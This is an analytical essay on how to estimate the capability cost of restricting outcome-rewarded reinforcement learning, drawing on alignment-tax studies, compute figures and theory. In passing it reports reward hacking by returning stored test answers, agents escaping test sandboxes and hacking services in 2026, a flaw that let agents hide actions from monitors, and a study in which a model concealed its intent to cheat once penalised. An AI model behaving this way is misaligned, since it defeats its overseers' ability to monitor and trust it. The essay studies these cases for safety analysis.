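# Estimating the capability cost of restricting outcome-rewarded training when developers publish no ablations

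## What is being estimated

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day, are trained in several stages. In one of the later stages, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score higher. Often the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the answer was right or the program ran. Some AI safety proposals would forbid developers to train on such outcome rewards. Others would allow them only over short stretches of work, or would replace them with rewards for individual steps that an overseer approves. Any of these rules might make models less capable, and that loss is called the rule's alignment tax. Measuring it directly would require two frontier models built with equal resources, one under the rule and one without it. No developer appears to have published such a pair, so every available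 estimate is indirect.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Suppose a hotel needs a Python function that merges overlapping bookings, and its programmer has written three tests for it: an empty list, two bookings that share a day, and a list in the wrong order.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes models built at the AI company Anthropic that were each pretrained on 400 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with Python code making up about a tenth. The result of pretraining is a base model. Given the first line of the booking function, it continues with whatever usually follows such a line. That may be a correct function or one with a common bug, because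 pretraining taught the model to predict likely text and never checked whether the code worked.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues the same next-token training on chosen examples. For the booking function, an example could be an engineer's finished solution or a recording of the whole job: opening the file, running the tests, seeing the unsorted list fail, adding a line that sorts it, and running the tests again. When another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples, this is called distillation.

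Reinforcement learning does not use the examples. The model might write sixteen versions of the function, and a computer runs each against the three tests. If five pass, training makes the choices in those five more likely and the choices in the other eleven less likely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets up its rewards for reasoning tasks this way. It checks the final answer in mathematics, and in coding it runs the program and checks the output. This kind of reward does not depend on the method, so a version that sorts the bookings properly earns the same as one that recognises the three test inputs and returns stored answers. Returning stored answers this way is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want, and it is a large part of why safety researchers want limits on this training.

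The order of the stages varies, and developers mix them. According to the account of DeepSeek's technical report in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company produced its reasoning model R1 with large-scale RL on rule-based rewards, then put it through a separate stage of safety training.

### Three different rules

The strictest rule is a ban on outcome-rewarded RL. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay, argues for avoiding such training because, once final results decide the reward, a model's written reasoning is no longer a trustworthy record of how it reached its answer, and training no longer aims at imitating people. Under a ban, the hotel's developer could show the model as many good booking functions as it could buy, but could not run the model's own attempts and reinforce the ones that pass.

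A ban on outcome-rewarded training is hard to define precisely. A developer could sample sixteen attempts, keep the five that pass, and fine-tune on those. Each update would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the outcomes would determine which attempts the model trained on. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, use a similar loop, in which a learned reward model selects the attempts, and class it as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The capability cost of a ban could change considerably depending on whether it covers such methods.

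A milder rule caps the optimisation horizon, the number of later steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. *h1* (2025) gives a simple way to formalise this. A task has H steps, and a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the first h of them are all correct and 0 otherwise, so the training objective is the probability of completing the first h steps without an error. Unrestricted training may set h equal to H, while a horizon rule keeps h below some limit. The booking function would stay within that limit, but a reward that arrives only when a whole reservation system works, after days of edits, would exceed it.

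This setting is easy to confuse with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a finished model completes at a stated success rate. Capping the setting might or might not lower the time horizon. In the discussion around *against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, one commenter considers limiting a third quantity, the length of the plans a system can make. The commenter claims this would sacrifice almost nothing, since nobody today would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, and someone replying doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a limit. Even if the claim is right, it has little bearing on a cap of hours or days, because customers do pay for tasks of that length.

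The remaining rule allows RL but only on process rewards, which judge each step itself rather than its outcome. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates the difference with an adviser on business decisions. Outcome-based training would reinforce whichever trades, product launches and hires later brought good returns. Process-based training would imitate the actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools helping the supervisor evaluate them. For the booking function, a reviewer would score each edit on its merits before anybody ran the tests. An approval reward is a process reward based on how useful a step looks to the overseer. *MONA* (2025) combines approval rewards with a short optimisation horizon.

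These rules need separate estimates. All else equal, though, the full ban reduces capability at least as much as either milder rule, because a developer allowed to use short-horizon outcome rewards or approval rewards can still train without them.

The proper baseline is whatever mixture of training methods a developer would find works best without a restriction, which may differ from training on outcomes alone. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that carry out long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end of a long attempt becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task grows, and that supervising the process has therefore become a central technical problem. Outcome-only training can still work well in a narrow domain. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports that an open 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on 90 tasks ranked first, when submitted,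 on the leaderboard of AppWorld, a test of agents that operate everyday apps.

### The alignment tax and its units

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that building an advanced AI that does what its makers intend requires extra code and testing and prevents them from always taking the fastest route. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, and proposed that a reasonably careful one would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two more years, whichever was less. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the phrase in a 2020 talk and distinguished two responses to the tax: persuading or coordinating developers to accept it, and doing research to reduce it.

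Askell and colleagues then measured how a very light safety measure affected capability. They tested models of different sizes with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen example conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The researchers warned that heavier interventions might still reduce capability, and a restriction on training is a much heavier intervention.

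The "cost" of a training restriction can mean lost performance, added expense or delay. These correspond to a distinction Kokotajlo (2020) draws in *Three kinds of competitiveness* between how well a system performs against its rivals, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can exist. Which kind matters most depends on the situation. In a race where the first system past some threshold takes everything, he points out, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

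Measured as performance, the effect of the restriction is the score gap at equal budget, U(B) − R(B), where U(B) is the score of the best unrestricted model on some test at total budget B and R(B) is the score of the best restricted one. This unit is the easiest to read but the hardest to compare, because fifteen points lost in the middle of a benchmark's range may reflect a small difference in training, while two points lost near the ceiling may reflect a large one.

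The capability cost can be expressed as a multiplier, m, the factor by which the restricted model's training budget must grow for it to match the unrestricted model. Formally, R(mB) = U(B), where R and U are the restricted and unrestricted models' scores as functions of budget and B is the unrestricted model's budget. If the unrestricted model scores 70% and the restricted model scores 55% on the same budget but reaches 70% on ten times as much, the gap is 15 points and m is 10. The multiplier is similar to compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match some other improvement.

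A similar conversion works after training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) proposes expressing a performance loss as the extra computation a model needs per task to recover the lost score. If the safer model always needs two attempts and the other needs one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% when a tenth of tasks need four attempts, but counting only the three extra attempts gives 30%.) He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling in a competitive market, whereas a 10x or 100x tax could perhaps be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. So an estimate accurate only to within a factor of three could settle some decisions and be useless for others.

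The remaining unit is delay. If the effective training budget, meaning compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows g-fold each year, then a restricted developer reaches m times today's budget after t years, where g^t = m. Hence

t = ln m / ln g.

With m = 10 and g = 4 the delay is about 1.7 years. The table gives the delay in years for other values.

| Multiplier m | g = 2 a year | g = 4 a year | g = 10 a year |
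|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The formula assumes that a finite multiplier m exists, meaning that a restricted model given enough resources reaches the unrestricted score. If the restricted model's scores level off below that score, no delay is long enough to catch up. The formula also treats m as fixed. If m grows with scale, the restricted developer falls further behind each year, and a value of m estimated from small models understates the lag at the frontier.

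The growth rate g may differ between restricted and unrestricted developers. Part of g comes from better algorithms, and some of those may be improvements to outcome-rewarded RL itself, which a restricted developer cannot use. A weaker product may also bring in less money for the next training run. If unrestricted models speed up AI research, the two regimes will no longer share the same g. And a developer who relies on human approval of steps may be able to buy computing power faster than it can hire competent reviewers. Most of these considerations push the true delay above the formula's answer. The delay also refers to a fixed target: after 1.7 years the restricted developer has matched today's unrestricted model, but the unrestricted developers have by then moved on. Estimating the lag from the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete, avoids the need for m but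 still assumes a steady trend.

### The better-measured tax on finished models

Most published measurements called "alignment tax" or "safety tax" show how much a model's benchmark score drops when developers add safety training after it has learned its skills, which is a different quantity from the one estimated here.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, and then applied RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. They defined the tax as the drop in scores from the instruction-tuned model to the RLHF model. As training went on and the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other remedies they tried.

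Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on s1.1-32B, a model fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. It averaged 63.40% on three tests of mathematics and science. Five passes over 1,000 safety examples with long reasoning lowered that average to 56.31%. The same number of examples with a short fixed thought and a flat refusal lowered it to 32.49%, below the 40.76% the model scored before reasoning training. The refusal examples also worked better as safety training, cutting the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, while the long-reasoning examples cut it to 30.8%. The capability loss varied considerably by model. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only about one point on graduate-level science questions after training on the long-reasoning examples.

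Later work has reduced the loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training the model on its own outputs kept about three more points of reasoning score than a matched baseline. Sun and colleagues claim to remove the loss altogether. Before applying a safety update, their method removes any part that conflicts with the reasoning update.

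None of these figures estimates the capability lost to a restriction, because they use the wrong baseline. Sun and colleagues formally define the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after it, or zero if the score did not drop. The starting model keeps what it learned from earlier training, including the outcome-rewarded training that a restriction would remove. The two losses also arise differently. A model that goes through safety training partly forgets a skill, which averaging weights can bring back, but averaging can't help a restricted model that never acquired the skill. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes defining the tax mathematically as the degree to which the direction of "safety" in a model's internal representations overlaps with the directions of its capabilities. This definition also starts from an existing model and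 measures the effect of a limited shift away from it.

The three models that Huang and colleagues tested had learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so their comparison neither adds nor removes outcome-rewarded RL. Sun and colleagues preserve reasoning partly by continuing to train on mathematics and code with outcome rewards, which a ban would forbid. The safety tax could therefore be near zero even if restricting outcome-rewarded training greatly reduced capability, or large even if the restriction had little effect.

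### The experiment that would answer the question

The ideal experiment trains two models at frontier scale from the same total budget, with the rule on outcome rewards as the only imposed difference. Giving both models equal pretraining and only one of them RL would overstate the capability lost to the restriction, because a developer under a ban would put the freed budget into more pretraining, more examples or more approval labels. Each team should choose its own best recipe within its rule. Each of the three rules needs a separate restricted model.

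One such pair at one budget gives only the score gap. Finding m takes runs at several budgets, and raising the restricted model's budget until it catches up could require a run ten times the size. It is cheaper to shrink the unrestricted run until its score falls to the restricted model's level. The ratio of the two budgets is then also a multiplier, but for a capability level below the frontier.

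A valid comparison needs several controls. The restricted model must not learn indirectly from outcome-trained models through distillation, synthetic training data or an outcome-trained overseer that approves its steps. Otherwise the comparison will understate how much capability the restriction removes, because the restricted model will still benefit from outcome-rewarded training. Both models should get the same number of tokens per task and equally good supporting software, because a model can score higher just by reasoning longer. The tests should be new to both models and include tasks lasting days, where a horizon limit would be most likely to reduce performance. Evaluators should also read successful attempts to check for reward hacking, so that exploiting a test does not count as capability.

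Developers' experience with each method is the hardest thing to equalise. They have spent years tuning outcome-rewarded RL and far less time on training with approval rewards. A comparison run tomorrow would measure the capability cost of adopting the rule at once, which is probably higher than the cost after several years of work on the alternatives. The later figure is the relevant one for a policy with a long phase-in, and to estimate it, experimenters would have to put comparable research effort into the restricted methods before starting the two final runs.

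## What developers publish, spend and pause

A frontier developer has most of what the ideal experiment needs: the base model, the finished model, the training recipe that connects them, and the compute to vary that recipe. Very little of this is public. Outsiders have a few figures for RL compute, some data on research budgets, and a record of several weeks in 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their RL training.

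### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the plainest statement about the size of the RL stage when it launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025. A bar chart in the launch presentation drew Grok 4's RL compute about as large as its pretraining compute, and about ten times as large as the RL compute for Grok 3. xAI did not publish the amounts behind the bars. OpenAI has said that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the training compute of the earlier o1, almost certainly meaning RL compute, but has not given the absolute amount for either.

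For other models, outsiders have to estimate. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the available figures. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the pretraining cost of its base model. Nvidia disclosed that it used 140,000 H100 chip-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 1.5 × 10²³ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for pretraining the Meta model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 RL steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the stage generated only about 460 million tokens.

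*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, adds estimates for two larger developers. Its figures cover all post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% (RL) | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's step counts |
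| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% (RL) | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | likely under 5% (post-training) | Kourabi and Patel, analysts' estimate |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | about 5% (post-training) | Kourabi and Patel, analysts' estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% (RL) | Epoch AI, from DeepSeek's report |
| Grok 4 | about 100% (RL) | xAI's launch chart |

The smallest figures in the table understate how much outcome-rewarded training matters. Before the RL stage, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore learned a good deal from teachers that had already been trained with RL. Under an industry-wide rule, there would be no new teachers of that kind.

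The figures also go out of date quickly. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. He added that companies were racing to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then slow to match theirs, roughly fourfold a year. The Grok 4 chart fits that projection.

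Even so, RL's large share of compute does not imply that a ban would cause a large capability loss, because compute is an input. The share does help estimate how much compute a ban would free. If a developer uses as many chip-hours on RL as on pretraining, and a ban makes it move them all to pretraining, its pretraining compute doubles. At fourfold annual growth, that is equal to six months of growth.

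If xAI's bars measured arithmetic operations rather than chip-hours, the freed budget is larger, because chips sit idle more often during RL. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints, an operation takes twice as much chip time in RL, so the freed budget would triple pretraining. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1–10%, and at that midpoint pretraining would grow more than fivefold. Comparing a model before and after RL therefore overstates the capability lost under a ban by roughly what this extra pretraining would add. The correction is larger still if the ban also frees the compute that developers now spend on RL experiments.

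### What documentation covers

System cards, the reports that companies release with new models, mostly describe how the finished model behaves, including its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how well it resists attacks. They usually cover training in a short passage that names the stages and the broad kinds of data. A reader can learn that the company used RL but not how the model would have performed without it.

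Developers in general have been disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on 100 indicators, reported an average of 40 points in its 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier. It found that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens to their models after release. xAI, which published the most direct public chart of RL's share, scored 14, tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. Even a perfect score would not show how much capability a developer would lose by restricting outcome-rewarded training, since a company can disclose exactly how much compute it used without comparing two ways of using it.

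European law requires more detail but limits who sees it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the compute used. They must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models, and officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive a narrower set of information about its capabilities and limits, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

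An official could in principle read why a developer chose outcome rewards, and the stated reason might rest on an internal comparison, but the Act does not require developers to run one. The Commission may also request further information when it needs it to assess compliance, but it would be unlikely to ask how much capability developers would lose under a rule that Europe has not adopted.

### Why no developer publishes the comparison

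Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Denain and Wu point out that if most research money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A published ablation could give rivals that answer. If it showed that a particular RL method improved capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, every competitor would know where to spend next.

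Developers' purchasing suggests that they take this risk seriously. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell RL training tasks, heard that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as a shared one. They also list keeping training priorities confidential as one reason developers build tasks themselves. According to Kourabi and Patel, several AI companies mostly stopped buying from the data contractor Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of it, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting.

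Price is the next obstacle. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, and a matched pair at frontier scale would mean repeating the largest of them. Costs have risen steeply since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic also told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, so a run made only for comparison would compete with paying work for chips.

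A company that could afford the run would still have little reason to do it well. Senior researchers could spend months tuning a restricted model that the company expects to be worse and never intends to sell. A careless version would be cheaper but would exaggerate how much capability the restriction removes, and a developer that opposed a proposed rule might welcome the exaggeration. If a company published such a comparison during a policy dispute, someone outside the company would need to check how hard it had tried to improve the restricted model.

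### What companies probably know internally

Developers already spend compute on smaller experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Their estimates are 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

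These estimates have wide error bars. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the company's final-run share to about 12%, which the analysis treats as a lower bound. The estimates also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, all three companies spend most of their research budgets on things other than final runs.

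Given how much developers spend on experiments, they have very likely run small ablations of their RL stage. Suppose a final run costs $100 million. Two runs at a hundredth of the scale, one with a given RL method and one without it, cost $2 million together, or less than 0.05% of the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside final runs in 2024. A company considering a tenfold increase in RL compute has good reason to run that comparison first. Some comparisons need little extra compute, because every developer has the version of its model from just before RL and can run the same tests on it.

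Frontier developers very probably know how much RL adds to a given model, and roughly how the gain changes as they add more. They are much less likely to know how much capability they would lose by restricting it, because an ordinary ablation removes a component without retuning the rest of the recipe to compensate. A company also has no product reason to test a cap on the optimisation horizon, or to find out how well approval rewards work after a year of tuning. It would have such results only if its safety researchers had asked for them, and the experiments would probably have used small models.

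### Spending on training environments

Without published results, what companies pay for outcome-rewarded training is only indirect evidence of its value. Much of the non-compute spending goes to RL environments, which combine a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site, with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in the technology news outlet The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year.

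Developers also pay for the compute needed to use the environments. Most of the interviewees' price estimates fell between $200 and $2,000 per task, while Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that RL uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If Anthropic spent the whole billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 of them and need another $1.2 billion of compute to train on them. If the tasks were cheaper, the same billion would buy more of them, and training on them would require more compute.

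Spending on this scale shows that Anthropic expected the environments to return more than their price, given everything else it could buy. Outsiders cannot infer the alignment tax from the spending, because the tax also depends on the best substitute that a ban would permit. Suppose the company expects the environments and the RL to add $10 billion of value. If the best permitted substitute, say a large collection of expert demonstrations, would add $9 billion for the same money, a ban costs $1 billion. If the substitute would add only $2 billion, the ban costs $8 billion. The company would buy the environments in both cases, and outsiders would see the same spending.

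Spending on environments also covers more than RL. Developers use environments to test models, and they fine-tune on successful attempts recorded in them. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer this kind of supervised fine-tuning because large RL systems are hard to build. A ban would therefore remove more of the environments' value if it also covered fine-tuning on selected successes.

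### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it tightened security and extended monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), smaller runs then resumed but the largest planned RL run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its GPT-6 Astra model, that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

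Anthropic made a similar announcement on 31 August. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company halted its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Anthropic then installed a classifier that detects attempts to probe the environment or reach the internet, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Most RL had resumed by the time of the statement, but some higher-risk environments were still waiting for a manual check or an updated classifier. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

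OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the frontier models restarted on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had its own agents attack the training environment. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated machines and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

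Neither company has published a figure for the losses from the pauses. OpenAI came closest in August, when it wrote that its higher security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It was referring to the engineering work of securing the environments, not to capability lost by doing less RL.

A figure would not have helped much, because a pause can only measure delay. By the previous section's delay formula, with budgets growing fourfold a year, a developer that loses 11 days of all progress is as far behind as one whose budget is about 4% too small, and two weeks corresponds to about 5%. Those percentages depend only on the length of the pause, so they would be the same whether outcome-rewarded RL were worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining or nothing. The true delay may also differ from the length of the pause, because staff can prepare data and run smaller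 experiments in the meantime, and restarting a large run can take time.

Both companies accepted weeks of delay from the pauses to reduce a security risk, and both then went back to the same kind of training. This is weak evidence that they consider outcome rewards hard to replace. Nobody could rebuild a training recipe in two weeks, and the incidents raised the question of how to contain agents, which a change of reward would not have settled quickly.

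The incidents also suggest that unrestricted training has expenses of its own. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays an October TechCrunch report, covers misconduct by Anthropic's agents that included bypassing paywalls and exploiting websites. Anthropic blamed some of it on flaws in its training environments that could have led models to expect a reward for finding loopholes. If that is right, unrestricted training leads to extra spending on monitoring and isolation, as well as lost weeks. A restricted developer might avoid some of this, and a full estimate of the tax should subtract whatever it avoids. Nobody has shown how much that would be, and a capable agent trained by other means might also need containing.

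### Restrictions already in force

Since October OpenAI has trained its frontier models with no connection to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can search and browse. OpenAI says that neither training nor most evaluation requires live access. This amounts to a public claim that the restriction does little harm, but OpenAI has not released measurements to support it. The restriction also does not change the reward, since agents in the offline world still earn their score by finishing the task.

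Another restriction is to hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, from the automated graders that assign rewards in RL. OpenAI has said it does this so that training does not push the model to write reasoning that merely looks good. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the danger. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks where it learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early in a way that the tests counted as success. The model often wrote down its intention to cheat, and a second model reading the text could catch it. When the researchers changed the reward to penalize such thoughts, the model stopped writing the intention down but often went on cheating.

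Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by not grading the reasoning, which is a training signal that could have discouraged bad reasoning or rewarded good steps. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many points a model loses or how much extra compute it needs as a result. A later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computation per task. That finding measures the effect of running a different model, which is separate from the effect of the rule on graders.

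The practice shows that a leading developer will accept a limit on its rewards for safety reasons, at least when it thinks it will lose little by doing so. But it is a poor model for the limits in the safety proposals, because it leaves outcome rewards fully in place and rules out a kind of process reward. A developer forced to use process rewards would have to decide whether the overseer may read and score the reasoning. Allowing this would give up the protection that OpenAI's practice provides, while forbidding it would leave the overseer only the actions to judge, which would probably give a weaker signal.

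### What outside evaluators could see

Outside evaluators working inside the companies may offer the best chance of seeing internal comparisons without full publication. Anthropic has committed to hosting them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as promising to do so regardless of what competitors do, while making other steps to slow frontier AI development conditional on the whole industry joining in.

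OpenAI has already let METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carry out a pilot review of its internal system earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

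That review shows that outsiders can examine a frontier company's internal systems in useful detail. But it covered security and monitoring, and neither company has publicly promised evaluators access to training ablations. Companies would have to grant that access explicitly, since a person checking whether agents can escape does not need to know how much a model's coding score rose during RL.

With permission, an evaluator could compare a model's scores before and after RL and check whether the company had seriously tried the alternatives, which the company would not do in public. It could then publish a coarse result, such as a multiplier between three and ten, without revealing the recipe. It would still depend on the experiments the company had already run, most of which would be small and would have removed RL without replacing it. To learn about a horizon cap or approval rewards, the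 evaluator would have to ask for new runs. At a hundredth of frontier scale, the researchers' time for these runs would probably cost the company more than the compute.

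## Theoretical reasons to expect a cost

Without such runs, theory can show that a restriction should lower the score on the reward that training optimises, and under what conditions the loss would be zero. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the loss.

### The inclusion argument

Take every strategy a model could learn and rank them by reward. If a rule removes some of them, the best remaining strategy may tie with the original best but cannot beat it. In symbols, if the permitted set P is part of the full set F, then for any reward r

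max over P of r ≤ max over F of r.

Approval rewards don't forbid any strategy, but they should still lower the reward earned on outcomes. Any strategy that approval training produces was also available to ordinary RL, which would have chosen it if it scored highest on outcomes. *MONA* therefore predicts that its method will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition".

The argument applies only to the reward measured in training. Suppose one version of the hotel's booking function returns stored answers, so it passes all three tests but handles only 5% of real bookings correctly. Another version sorts and merges properly but mishandles the empty list, so it passes two tests and handles 98% of real bookings correctly. Unrestricted training favors the first version. If a reviewer rejects stored answers, the developer gets a lower test score but a much better function. The same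 pattern appeared in *MONA*'s coding experiment.

This makes a negative tax possible, but an unrestricted developer is free to copy the restricted recipe. If it judges recipes by what it really wants, it will switch whenever the restricted one works better, so its best score at budget B, U(B), can't fall below the restricted developer's, R(B). A restriction improves real capability only while the unrestricted developer fails to notice that its models are worse than they look. Customers would soon report a broken booking function, but a subtly wrong research report might go unnoticed for years.

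Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome rewards favour shortcuts quite generally. In their model, each task has a logical structure and a surface feature, such as a variable name, that happens to correlate with the right answer. They assume that on the training tasks the surface feature is much easier to learn than the logic, and predicts the reward so well that the logic adds nothing, so training settles on the shortcut. Error on new tasks cannot fall below (1 − η)δ, where η is the share of reasoning problems on which the shortcut still works and δ is the minimum error rate on the rest. With η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the model gets at least 10% of new tasks wrong, however many more tasks of the same kind it trains on. Checking each step blocks the shortcut, because the shortcut cannot produce valid intermediate steps.

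That result depends mostly on the first assumption, which developers try to make false by varying their tasks and hiding their tests. The theory also supports adding step checks, but an unrestricted developer can add them while keeping the outcome reward, so the theory does not show any benefit from removing that reward.

### Strategies an overseer would not endorse

In the second game of its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An overseer scoring each move by how good it looked would have given it a low score, and training on those scores would have taught AlphaGo to avoid it. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, concedes that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with its method.

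The loss is smaller than the example suggests, because an overseer only has to recognise a good step, which is often easier than thinking of it. A model trained on approval can propose many steps and learn from those the overseer approves, so it can outperform the people who judge it. The judging can also be slow and expensive. *MONA* allows prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects, as long as nobody scores an action by observing its consequences. The model may also explain its proposals to the overseer, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer to approve a bad step.

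Go is also unusual in having a perfect reward, because winning is exactly the goal. In a task with a flawed grader, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer often can't tell which. Forbidding all such strategies gives up some real capability along with some score gains that came only from exploiting the grader.

How much real capability is lost depends on the work. A competent engineer can probably recognise most good ways of fixing a booking system, so the loss there should be smaller than in areas such as chip layout, where a simulator can check a design that no engineer would have endorsed halfway through. A cap on the optimisation horizon has a narrower effect. It still rewards surprising moves that pay off within the cap, but not those that pay off much later, like Move 37.

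### When process rewards lose nothing

The capability cost can be zero even if the overseer is wrong about some things. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give the exact condition in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* At any point in a task, an action's value is the total reward a model can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Every strategy that is best under the process reward is also best for the outcome if and only if, at every point, each action with the highest process value also has the highest outcome value.

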